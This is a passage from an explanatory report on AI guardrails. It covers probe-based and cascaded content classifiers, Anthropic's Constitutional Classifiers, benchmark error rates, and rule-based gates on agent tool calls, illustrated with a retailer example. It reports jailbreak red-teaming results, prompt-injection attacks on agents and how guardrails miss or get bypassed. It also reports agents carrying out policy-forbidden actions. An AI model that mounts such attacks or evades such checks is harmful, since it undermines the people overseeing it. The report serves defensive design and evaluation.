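Training a probe is difficult because each training conversation has one label, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph. Anthropic's researchers therefore gave more weight to tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless without a large penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, which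 stops one odd token from triggering a flag.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through fewer successful attacks than a very small separate classifier and nearly matched a larger one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A probe's weights fit one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe. A retailer that rents a closed model can't add a probe because it has no access to the activations.

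Alibaba researchers describe a more elaborate version in *PGuard* (2026) that combines activations from several layers. Two of its three variants also keep a summary of earlier tokens. Those two did better on general safety tests, but the simpler third variant did best on questions about cyberattacks and weapons. In the researchers' own measurements, PGuard added 0.82% to 2.26% to the running time of a 122-billion-parameter model.

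### Thresholds and cascades

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a guardrail's score into a label. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, a guard model called Shieldstral scores each post on ten questions, one for each kind of harm. If all ten scores are below 0.5, the post counts as safe. Otherwise, it gets the label with the highest score.

Suppose a customer writes, "This kettle nearly killed me," and a classifier gives the email a violence score of 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the email. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would let it through, along with some real threats. Lowering a threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false positive rate.

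A deployer can choose a threshold by first deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. Cunningham and colleagues ran classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and set thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the collection. A deployer can also use different thresholds for different harms. If a guard model returns only a label, there may be no score to apply a threshold to, so the deployer has to reword the policy instead.

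A cascade uses two classifiers with separate thresholds to save computing power. The first needs little computing power and checks everything, passing anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first classifier's threshold can be low because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to find content on those subjects, and a policy-reading model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

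### Checking the question, the answer or both

The deployer also chooses what text to submit. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that can judge the user's message, the assistant's answer, or the two together. Checking only the message takes less computation, but it misses harmful answers to harmless questions. Some answers, such as "Yes, but use twice as much", can't be judged without the question.

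What a guardrail can block also depends on when it checks. The retailer sends each email as a whole, so its guardrail can check the finished draft. Many chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a check at the end is too late to stop the user from reading it. One solution is to check the answer every few tokens and stop when the score crosses the threshold. When the PGuard researchers replayed unsafe answers that their system had detected, it had flagged 86.3% of them within the first tenth of the text, though this figure excludes the unsafe answers it missed. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes if the check finds something unsafe.

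### From a label to a decision

In OneShield, the detectors only report what they find, and a separate policy manager decides whether to pass, mask or block the text. DeLuca and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows a person's name and mildly offensive language but blocks any sentence that combines a name with hateful content. A single detector couldn't apply this rule, because it has no access to the other detectors' findings. The policy manager can also apply different privacy rules in Europe and California.

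The retailer can likewise give each label its own response. If a customer's email contains a card number, the software can mask the number and pass the rest to the model. If the draft about the free kettle is labelled R1, the software can send it back to the model with the rule, ask for a rewrite and check the new version. If the new version also fails, or if the label is R2, a member of staff takes over. The retailer could block a threatening email, but may prefer to have somebody read it.

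Human review works best when the user can wait. IBM used OneShield as a bot for InstructLab, an open-source project that accepts training examples from the public. The bot commented on possible violations and held each flagged submission until one of about ten reviewers had checked it. The bot flagged 8.25% of more than 1,200 submissions, and the reviewers confirmed the flags.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

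Anthropic's latest published classifier system combines a probe, a cascade and a check of the whole exchange. It grew out of the simpler design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that listed allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. It then had Claude generate example requests and answers, translated and reworded them, and trained the classifiers on the results.

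In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, although the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. Of 339 participants, one found what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked across all eight test questions, and another came close.

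Further testing showed that some harmful exchanges looked harmless when the classifiers judged the input and output separately. The attacks also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, but another lowered it only to 49%. Anthropic's researchers worried that attackers would find methods that preserved more of the model's ability.

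They therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message, then checks the answer in the context of that message as the model writes it. To compare the designs, they paid testers to try to get protected models to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the new one. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old design.

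To reduce the compute needed, the researchers put a classifier about a third of the size in front of the exchange classifier. The small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% to the larger one. With newer models and more efficient software, this system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. The updated larger classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself, so the cascade was responsible for only part of the saving. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

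In the final version, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaces the small classifier. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Each *z* is a raw score before conversion to a number between 0 and 1, and higher values mean stronger evidence of harm. Suppose the system blocks anything above 0, the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the answer continues. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the result is 1.55 and the system stops the answer. These scores and the blocking threshold are invented, but the weights are Anthropic's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers gave more similar scores, so combining them helped less.

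Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

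The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. During a month of trials on real traffic to Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. However, Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

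Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found one or two high-risk vulnerabilities in that many attempts, so this result doesn't show that the final system is more secure. The security comparison is also less exact because the researchers changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between campaigns. There is stronger evidence that the final system uses much less compute than the exchange classifier.

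Anthropic tested its own system on a narrow set of harms. Determined attackers had great difficulty getting detailed help with the weapons covered by the tests, but the results don't show how well the same design would detect harassment or an unauthorised promise of a free product. The researchers also found that faults in the software around the classifiers could let jailbreaks through even when the classifiers worked, so they recommend testing the system end to end.

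## How accurate are content guardrails, and what do their errors cost?

A content guardrail can pass a harmful message, such as a request for instructions on making poisonous gas, or block a harmless one, such as a customer's complaint to a retailer that her kettle nearly killed her. Published scores often combine these two errors into one number, although they have different consequences for the retailer.

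*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of guardrails against jailbreaks, rates each guardrail separately on security, efficiency and utility. Security is measured by the pass rate, which is the share of attacks that the guardrail treats as safe, and the attack success rate, which is the share that also get past the model's own refusals and produce a harmful answer. Efficiency covers extra memory and added delay, which is the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. Utility is how little the guardrail interferes with ordinary users.

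Suppose the retailer tests a guardrail on 100 harmful and 100 harmless emails, and the guardrail flags 90 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate, the share of harmful items it lets through, is 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 90 out of 95, or about 95%. Many papers also report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision with recall, the share of harmful items caught. This guardrail's F1 is about 92.

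Unlike precision and F1, the miss rate and the false positive rate don't depend on how many emails of each kind the retailer receives, because each rate is calculated from only one kind.

### When harmful messages are rare

Half of the emails in that test were harmful, a much larger share than in a shop's inbox. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail catches 90 of those. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. At a rate of 0.05%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and about 15% of its alarms are right.

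The general formula is

precision = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies it to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of the images in a stream are synthetic, about nine in ten alerts from one combined detector would be false. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured the same effect directly. On two collections of data in which most items were true cases, a detector's alerts were right 95.5% of the time on average. On a third, where only 10.5% were true cases, its alerts were right 18.3% of the time. The formula had predicted 17.7%.

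Tests of content guardrails often use balanced data too. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on the same 1,400 or so items, about half of them harmful. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones, so about 89% of its flags were correct. At the same rates, the retailer would get nearly 97,000 false flags and 81 correct ones in a million messages. The real number of false flags should be lower, because many of the paper's harmless items sound dangerous and most of the retailer's messages don't.

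If the guardrail blocks automatically, the retailer blocks 111 harmless messages for every harmful one at the 1% false-positive rate, and between five and six at the 0.05% rate. That may be acceptable if the harm is grave and a blocked customer can rephrase, but it is not acceptable if the harm is a rude word and the blocked customer is reporting an injury.

Human review can prevent users from being turned away by mistake, but someone has to read every alarm. At two minutes per alarm, that takes about 336 hours with a 1% false-alarm rate and about 20 hours with a 0.05% rate. At the 1% rate, only one alarm in 112 is real, so reviewers may also start dismissing alarms out of habit. Review can't catch the 10 harmful messages that the guardrail missed, because they never reach a reviewer.

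A rate of 0.05% is achievable in some settings. Anthropic's probe-based classifiers flagged about that share of real traffic, though they covered a narrow set of harms. In the retailer's case, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009% for half of all alarms to be correct.

The retailer could also have people review only the cases where the guardrail is unsure. For every model that Hu scored this way, setting aside the least confident decisions reduced the error rate on the rest, though the size of the reduction varied widely between models. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were also overconfident, so a stated confidence of 95% did not mean the model was right 95% of the time.

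### Nine guardrails against nine attacks

Wang and colleagues tested nine guardrails, some of them in two versions, against nine kinds of attack on Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and an attack counted as successful only if its answer got the highest score. The table gives averages across the nine attacks for some of the guardrail versions.

| Guardrail | Text it checks | Attacks it passed | Attacks that succeeded |
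|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.7% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Answer | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard | Answer | 22.5% | 22.5% |

Even the best guardrail cut the attack success rate by less than half. The original Llama Guard let through 70.4% of the attack prompts, but only 22.7% succeeded because Llama 3 refused most of those that got through. A vendor that quotes only the attack success rate may be crediting its guardrail with the effect of the model's safety training.

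GuardReasoner, one of the stronger guardrails, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and the version that checks prompts was among the slowest. Most of the others added no more than half a second. Checking the answer usually takes longer than checking the prompt, because the guardrail has to wait for the model to finish. Checking the prompt can save time when it blocks a message before the model starts.

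The false positive rate depended heavily on which harmless prompts the researchers chose. One version of a guardrail called SelfDefend wrongly flagged 22.1% of 1,000 prompts that sound toxic but aren't. On 805 ordinary instructions, the highest false positive rate was 8.3%, from a different guardrail. Even that rate would produce about 83,000 false alarms in the retailer's million messages.

### Newer comparisons and commercial products

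*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including both dedicated guardrails and general models instructed to act as guardrails. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor.

The best dedicated guard model and the best general model did about equally well at catching plainly harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, the guard model, caught 94.9% and wrongly flagged none of the harmless requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the general model, caught 93.5% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request, and gpt-oss-120b took 0.72 seconds.

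Qwen3Guard's perfect score on harmless requests leaves its actual false positive rate uncertain, because the test included only 300 of them. A guardrail with an actual rate of 1% would raise no false alarms on 300 harmless requests about one time in twenty. Qwen3Guard's rate could therefore be close to 0.05% or close to 1%, which in the retailer's case is the difference between 500 false alarms and 10,000.

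The results for jailbreaks were much worse. Lakera Guard, now called Check Point AI Guardrails, caught 95.3% of them in its default setting but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues had written harmless requests in the same unusual forms as the jailbreaks and counted any flag on them as a mistake. A vendor that considers the form a reason to block wouldn't count those flags as mistakes. Few of the retailer's customers write like that, so Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on ordinary email could be far lower, but this test can't show by how much. General models did better. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts, though leading closed models cost ten to a hundred times as much per prompt as dedicated detectors.

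Two dedicated detectors performed best on prompt injection. PIGuard, an open model, caught 92.1% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false positive rate of 14.4%. No general model caught more than 69.2%, but Waibl and colleagues had asked those models to look for harm, not injected instructions.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) compares several well-known guardrails on an easier set of 1,000 harmless prompts, such as a request for an email asking a professor for more time. The study also ran more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts against ChatGLM3-6B, a model with weak safety training. The last column of the table applies the paper's rates to the retailer's million messages.

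| Guardrail | Jailbreaks caught | False positive rate | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 93.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 72.0% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 53.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.6% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

GuardrailAgent's lead needs independent confirmation because the researchers built the system themselves. It also takes 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 seconds to check an answer, a delay most people would notice in a live chat but not in email. It costs $6,000 to $9,000 per million messages, whereas Qwen3Guard would cost about $129 per million prompts at the price in BELLS-O. Llama Guard 4 has the best rate in the last column, at 0.1%, but that rate rests on a single flagged prompt, and a second would have doubled it.

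Outsiders therefore do test commercial products, though unevenly. None of the comparisons by Wang, Chang and their colleagues includes F5's AI Guardrails or Fastino Labs' GLiGuard, whose published speed and accuracy figures come from its developer. Waibl and colleagues left Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers out of BELLS-O because deployers can't install them in their own systems, so BELLS-O can't be used to check Anthropic's results. They also point out that the AI Guardrails Index, a comparison of 24 systems, was produced by the vendor Guardrails AI, whose own products top most categories.

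### Subjects and written policies

An average score can hide whole subjects that a guardrail doesn't cover. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 safety policies in eight fields, including finance, law and social media. A language model with few restrictions wrote examples that broke each rule. The researchers then had harmless versions written on the same topics, so a guardrail couldn't pass the test by recognising the topic alone. Two of the researchers are also affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company.

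They tested 19 guardrails. The table gives the share of harmful items that six of them caught in four areas.

| Guardrail | Private messaging | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B), IBM | 81.6% | 86.0% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard, Allen AI | 85.1% | 77.1% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta | 54.8% | 60.6% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| Bedrock Guardrail, Amazon | 27.9% | 53.0% | 37.4% | 79.7% |
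| OmniMod API, OpenAI | 14.7% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 46.9% |
| Azure Content Safety, Microsoft | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The commercial services at the bottom of the table are not necessarily bad at the job they were built for. A filter for violence and hate isn't designed to flag a plan for insider trading, and Kang and colleagues tested the services against rules that their developers may never have meant them to enforce. But a bank would be wrong to assume that the Azure filter covers financial crime. The services may also have changed since 2025.

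Llama Guard's performance on some common kinds of harm fell as Meta extended the series to cover more kinds. Across the 19 guardrails, misses were generally more common than false alarms. The pattern was similar in Hu's later test, where dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than general models, but several missed more of the harmful items on subjects outside their documented coverage.

### Languages other than English

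A guardrail that works in English may miss many more harmful answers in another language. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model that checks answers. The model's developer tested it on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages, and reported that it missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages and cultures, likewise found that every family of models scored highest in English. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 of 97.3 in English, and the researchers warn that such scores misrepresent how guardrails perform in languages with less training data.

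The gap varies by model. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compared AI agent guards' verdicts on the same material in different languages. Five small general models caught about one percentage point less on average, but one of them, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, changed its verdict on 11.1% of items in Amharic and 10.8% in Swahili. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B showed no shift in any group of languages.

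Leading models' own refusals now vary less between languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test with 13 recent models. For those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali and Swahili was within one percentage point of the rate in widely used languages. For a customer who writes in Bengali, a small guardrail in front of one of these models may therefore be a weaker check than the model's own refusals.

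### Why scores don't carry over

One reason is that the test may resemble the training data. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used detector had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data, but an F1 of zero on 200 unseen examples. The unseen examples may also have differed in kind, which could account for some of the drop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts that the researchers wrote, and every guardrail did worse on the new prompts.

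The overlap can also be hard to see. Waibl and colleagues used a Mistral model to write some of their harmful prompts, and a small Mistral model then came first in their trial with a detection rate of 97%. When they had a different model reword those prompts, the small model's rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' rates hardly changed. The small model had apparently been detecting the other Mistral model's writing style as well as the harmful content.

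A guardrail may also do well on one kind of text and badly on another. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrails on prompts, final answers and the reasoning that models write before answering. PolyGuard-8B, one of the most balanced on prompts, missed 9.58% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe ones. Its F1 was only 15.25 on reasoning and 29.89 on final answers. A retailer that wants to check its assistant's replies therefore can't rely on a guardrail's score on prompts.

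Most tests use single messages, but long conversations are usually harder for guardrails. Wang and colleagues compared guardrail versions that checked whole messages for harm. One automated attack that adapts over several turns succeeded 64% of the time against the best of these and at least 91% of the time against the others. *BELLS-O* doesn't test conversations.

In *Alignment Is Local*, An, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a phone's screen, using a short safety instruction in the system prompt as the safeguard rather than a separate filter. They tried 43 harmful goals, both as single requests and as conversations in which the user pressed the goal over four turns. The success rate was higher in conversations than for single requests, rising from 37.2% to 58.1% for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 23.8% to 44.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 14.5% to 34.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of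 the increase probably comes from giving the user four chances instead of one. For Claude and GPT, longer conversations raised the rate by a similar amount without the safety instruction, so the instruction failed to deal with an added risk rather than becoming weaker.

Kang and colleagues found instead that guardrails were more reliable on conversations than on single requests. Their conversations were finished texts in which the user's intent gradually became clear, so the guardrail had more evidence by the end. The other two tests measured whether anything stopped an attack while it was still going on. A retailer that reviews completed conversations overnight can expect results closer to those of Kang and colleagues than a retailer that has to block attacks during a live chat.

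Attackers change their approach when a guardrail stops them, so a score on a fixed set of prompts tends to overstate the protection against determined attackers.

### Measuring errors on the retailer's own email

The retailer can estimate its false positive rate without a benchmark by running the guardrail on past emails. Since almost all of them are harmless, the share it flags will be close to the false positive rate, and staff can read the flagged emails to exclude any that were flagged correctly. The sample has to be large, because at a rate of 0.05% the retailer would need about 20,000 emails to expect ten false alarms.

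The retailer learns almost nothing about misses from the same exercise, because 20,000 emails might contain only two harmful ones. To measure misses, it has to write its own harmful messages, covering its rules, its customers' languages and multi-turn conversations. It can then try different thresholds on both the emails and the written messages, and work out how many customers each threshold would turn away and how many alarms its staff would have to read.

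## How do guardrails control what an agent does?

A content guardrail may approve a retail assistant's reply "I've refunded your $38 for the kettle" because nothing in the text breaks a rule. The text would be the same if the assistant had sent the money to another customer, or had already refunded the same kettle last week. To catch these mistakes, the retailer has to check the refund, not just the reply, before sending any money.

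Such mistakes can also go unnoticed. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested an airline customer service agent built on GPT-4o mini, using simulated tasks from τ²-bench. The agent's instructions included the airline's policy, but the booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even a cancellation that the policy forbade. In 78% of the failures, the booking database ended up wrong even though no tool had returned an error.

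### Checking a refund before it happens

An action guardrail checks a tool call after the harness receives it from the model and before the harness runs it. The harness passes the call to the guardrail, which collects facts from sources the retailer trusts, such as the order database, and evaluates a rule. The guardrail then allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person. After a denial, the harness usually returns the reason to the model so that it can try something else. The decision also goes into the trace.

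The retailer's rule for refunds might have three conditions:

| Condition | Source of the facts | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is at most $100 | The tool call | Ask a member of staff |
| The order belongs to this customer | The order database and the customer's login | Deny |
| The order has had no earlier refund | The payment records | Ask a member of staff |

The customer with the cracked kettle has logged in, so the harness has her customer number, 530. The model proposes a refund of $38 on order 4417. The guardrail allows the call because all three conditions hold: the amount is under $100, the order database lists customer 530 as the buyer, and the payment records show no earlier refund.

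Now suppose the model swaps two digits and proposes a refund of $38 on order 4471. The amount is fine and nobody has refunded that order, but the order belongs to customer 611. The guardrail denies the call and returns the reason, so the model can look up the right order and try again. A check that tested only whether the assistant may issue refunds would have allowed this refund.

Whether the rule produces the right decision depends on where its facts come from. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a guardrail of this kind, called a gate, that takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from what the model writes. If a prompt injection leads the model to state that the customer has approved a payment, the statement does not affect the decision. But the gate trusts the records, so false data in them can produce a wrong decision.

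The designer also has to decide what happens when a fact is missing, for example because the order database is down. Reddy and colleagues' gates allow the call if the gate itself crashes, which avoids blocking legitimate work. In Yu and colleagues' system, a rule that requires a confirmation blocks the call if there is no record of one, but a rule that forbids something allows the call if the relevant fact is missing. The retailer would probably prefer to hold payment calls until the database is back.

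### What fixed rules achieved in tests

Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of the airline's tools. The gates checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the number of passengers stayed the same, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. Each gate was a short piece of code that read the database and called no model. The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates, and the benchmark scored the final state of the database.

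The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat of the experiment with 15 new attempts per task showed a similar rise, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26.0% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8.0%.

Blocking actions helped the agent finish its work because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in a state from which the task can't succeed, while a refusal gives the agent another chance. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something, which supports this explanation. But on one task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times. Reddy and colleagues didn't test how much of the gain came from the reasons the gates returned rather than from the blocking itself.

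Most of the correct refusals came from the cancellation gate, which refused 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate refused 42, but only two of those were right. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the same four gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers did not repeat that experiment, and the plausible range for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

The gates didn't help in a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already rejected forbidden requests. On eight tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug that made a gate block corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

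People wrote those gates by hand. Yu and colleagues at the company Corners instead have a language model read a written policy and propose rules. Ordinary code then repairs or discards the faulty ones, and a gate enforces the remaining rules without calling a model. They tested this on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, using an open 26-billion-parameter model as the agent. They counted violations by applying a separate set of hand-written rules to the records of each run.

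| | Airline, no gate | Airline, with gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Runs that completed the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that completed the task with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Part of the airline improvement came from the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the gate compared with 353 without it. In retail, the agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, but broke fewer rules. The differences in the second row could be due to chance, although the airline agent did become significantly better at completing a task on several consecutive attempts.

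The size of the effect also depends on how one reads the policy's requirement that the customer confirm a change before it is made. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate are lower, at 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. The gate still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

The same ten airline rules also worked with a second agent model, Llama 3.3 70B, where violations fell from 86.9% to 7.1% of changes, so a deployer may be able to switch models without rewriting its rules. Corners has published the rules but not the code that produces and enforces them, so outsiders can check only part of this result.

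### When a rule blocks legitimate work

Yu and colleagues also tested their gate against prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated workplaces. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each workplace. A central rule let the agent act only on targets the user had named, such as a recipient or a web address. In the banking workplace, it could also pay people already in the account's history. The table gives the share of attacks that reached their goal and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

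| Workplace | Attacks, no gate | Attacks, with gate | Tasks, no gate | Tasks, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The rule made the Slack agent nearly useless. Its ordinary tasks often involved opening a link or posting to a channel it had found in somebody's message, and the rule treated those targets the same as ones an attacker had planted. The rule interfered less often with the banking tasks, because most of them involved paying people the user had named or paid before.

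The attack results have two weaknesses. Yu and colleagues had some knowledge of the attacks when they wrote the policies, and the benchmark's score leaves out some harm. In 8 of 288 banking trials, an injection still caused a payment that the policy permitted.

The retailer's refund tool should resemble the banking case because the right recipient is already in the order record. If the retailer also wanted the assistant to follow links in suppliers' emails, the same kind of rule would block much of that work.

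### Using a model as the judge

A deployer could instead give the policy and the proposed call to a second language model and ask whether the call is allowed. Yu and colleagues rebuilt such a verifier, based on the published system PolicyGuard, and compared it with their gate on the airline tasks. The verifier read the conversation before every change the agent proposed.

The gate took about three millionths of a second per decision. The verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 runs and increased the average running time by 74%, from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. The agent completed 47.6% of runs with the gate and 47.2% with the verifier, so the extra time brought no measurable benefit. When the researchers used a local model as the verifier, the agent completed 16.0% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32.0% with the gate. The verifier was the researchers' own reconstruction of a competing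 design, so the original might do better.

Model judges can also get plain facts wrong. To check their hand-written rules, Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 changes. Its judgments differed from the rules on 77, and 30 of those differences were factual errors by the model. For example, it marked bookings made 23 hours earlier as past a 24-hour cancellation deadline. Ordinary code can compare two times correctly. The rules were wrong in three cases, and nearly all the rest depended on how one interpreted the policy.

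A language-model judge does better when it has explicit rules to apply. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested a set of logical rules, a hand-written program and a language model on the same facts about 20 scenarios, and all three got every scenario right. The model's accuracy fell to 75% when its prompt kept the facts but left out the explicit rules. It wrongly blocked four permitted scenarios and allowed one it should have denied. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the perfect scores don't show how any of the three would handle an unfamiliar case.

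Fixed rules can't decide questions of meaning, such as whether an email is a fair summary of a document. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with a model's judgment. Fixed conditions specify which tool the agent may call and with which values, and a model answers a narrow yes-or-no question about the text. The model receives only the document and the draft email, not the whole conversation. If an attacker fools the model, the agent still can't send the email to anyone the fixed conditions don't allow.

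The retailer can use code to check all three conditions on a refund. A model judge would be more useful for deciding whether the customer's description of the damage fits the returns policy, and it could send doubtful cases to staff.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Some actions are safe only after certain others. Tiffany and colleagues, mostly at Google, give the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week." The agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. A simple list of permitted tools would have to include both, which would let the agent send any amount to anyone.

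Their system, Sapien, can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender, and for an amount, that appears in the results. To enforce this, it keeps track of which steps the agent has completed and what each tool returned. The equivalent for the retailer would be:

look up an order → refund that order, for no more than the price in its record

Under this rule, the assistant couldn't refund an order it hadn't looked up in the same conversation.

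Sapien has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model's only inputs are the user's request and the tool descriptions, so instructions hidden in an email or web page can't influence the policy. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks on a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the list.

To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any series of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a harsh test because it ignores the model's own resistance to attacks. Across four models, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo's short tasks, compared with 83–87% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, it ruled out 62.5–85%, compared with 22.5–35%. More than four-fifths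 of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, such as false statements in a report, which fixed conditions can't check.

The agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a policy than without one. It also took longer, mostly because a model has to write the policy before work can start. Toolathlon tasks took 679 seconds on average instead of 548. The fixed checks took less than a millisecond per step.

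Sapien is designed to treat the user's request as legitimate. This suits a personal assistant but not a shop's customer service agent, because a customer can ask for a refund on somebody else's order. The shop would still need its own rule that applies whatever the customer asks.

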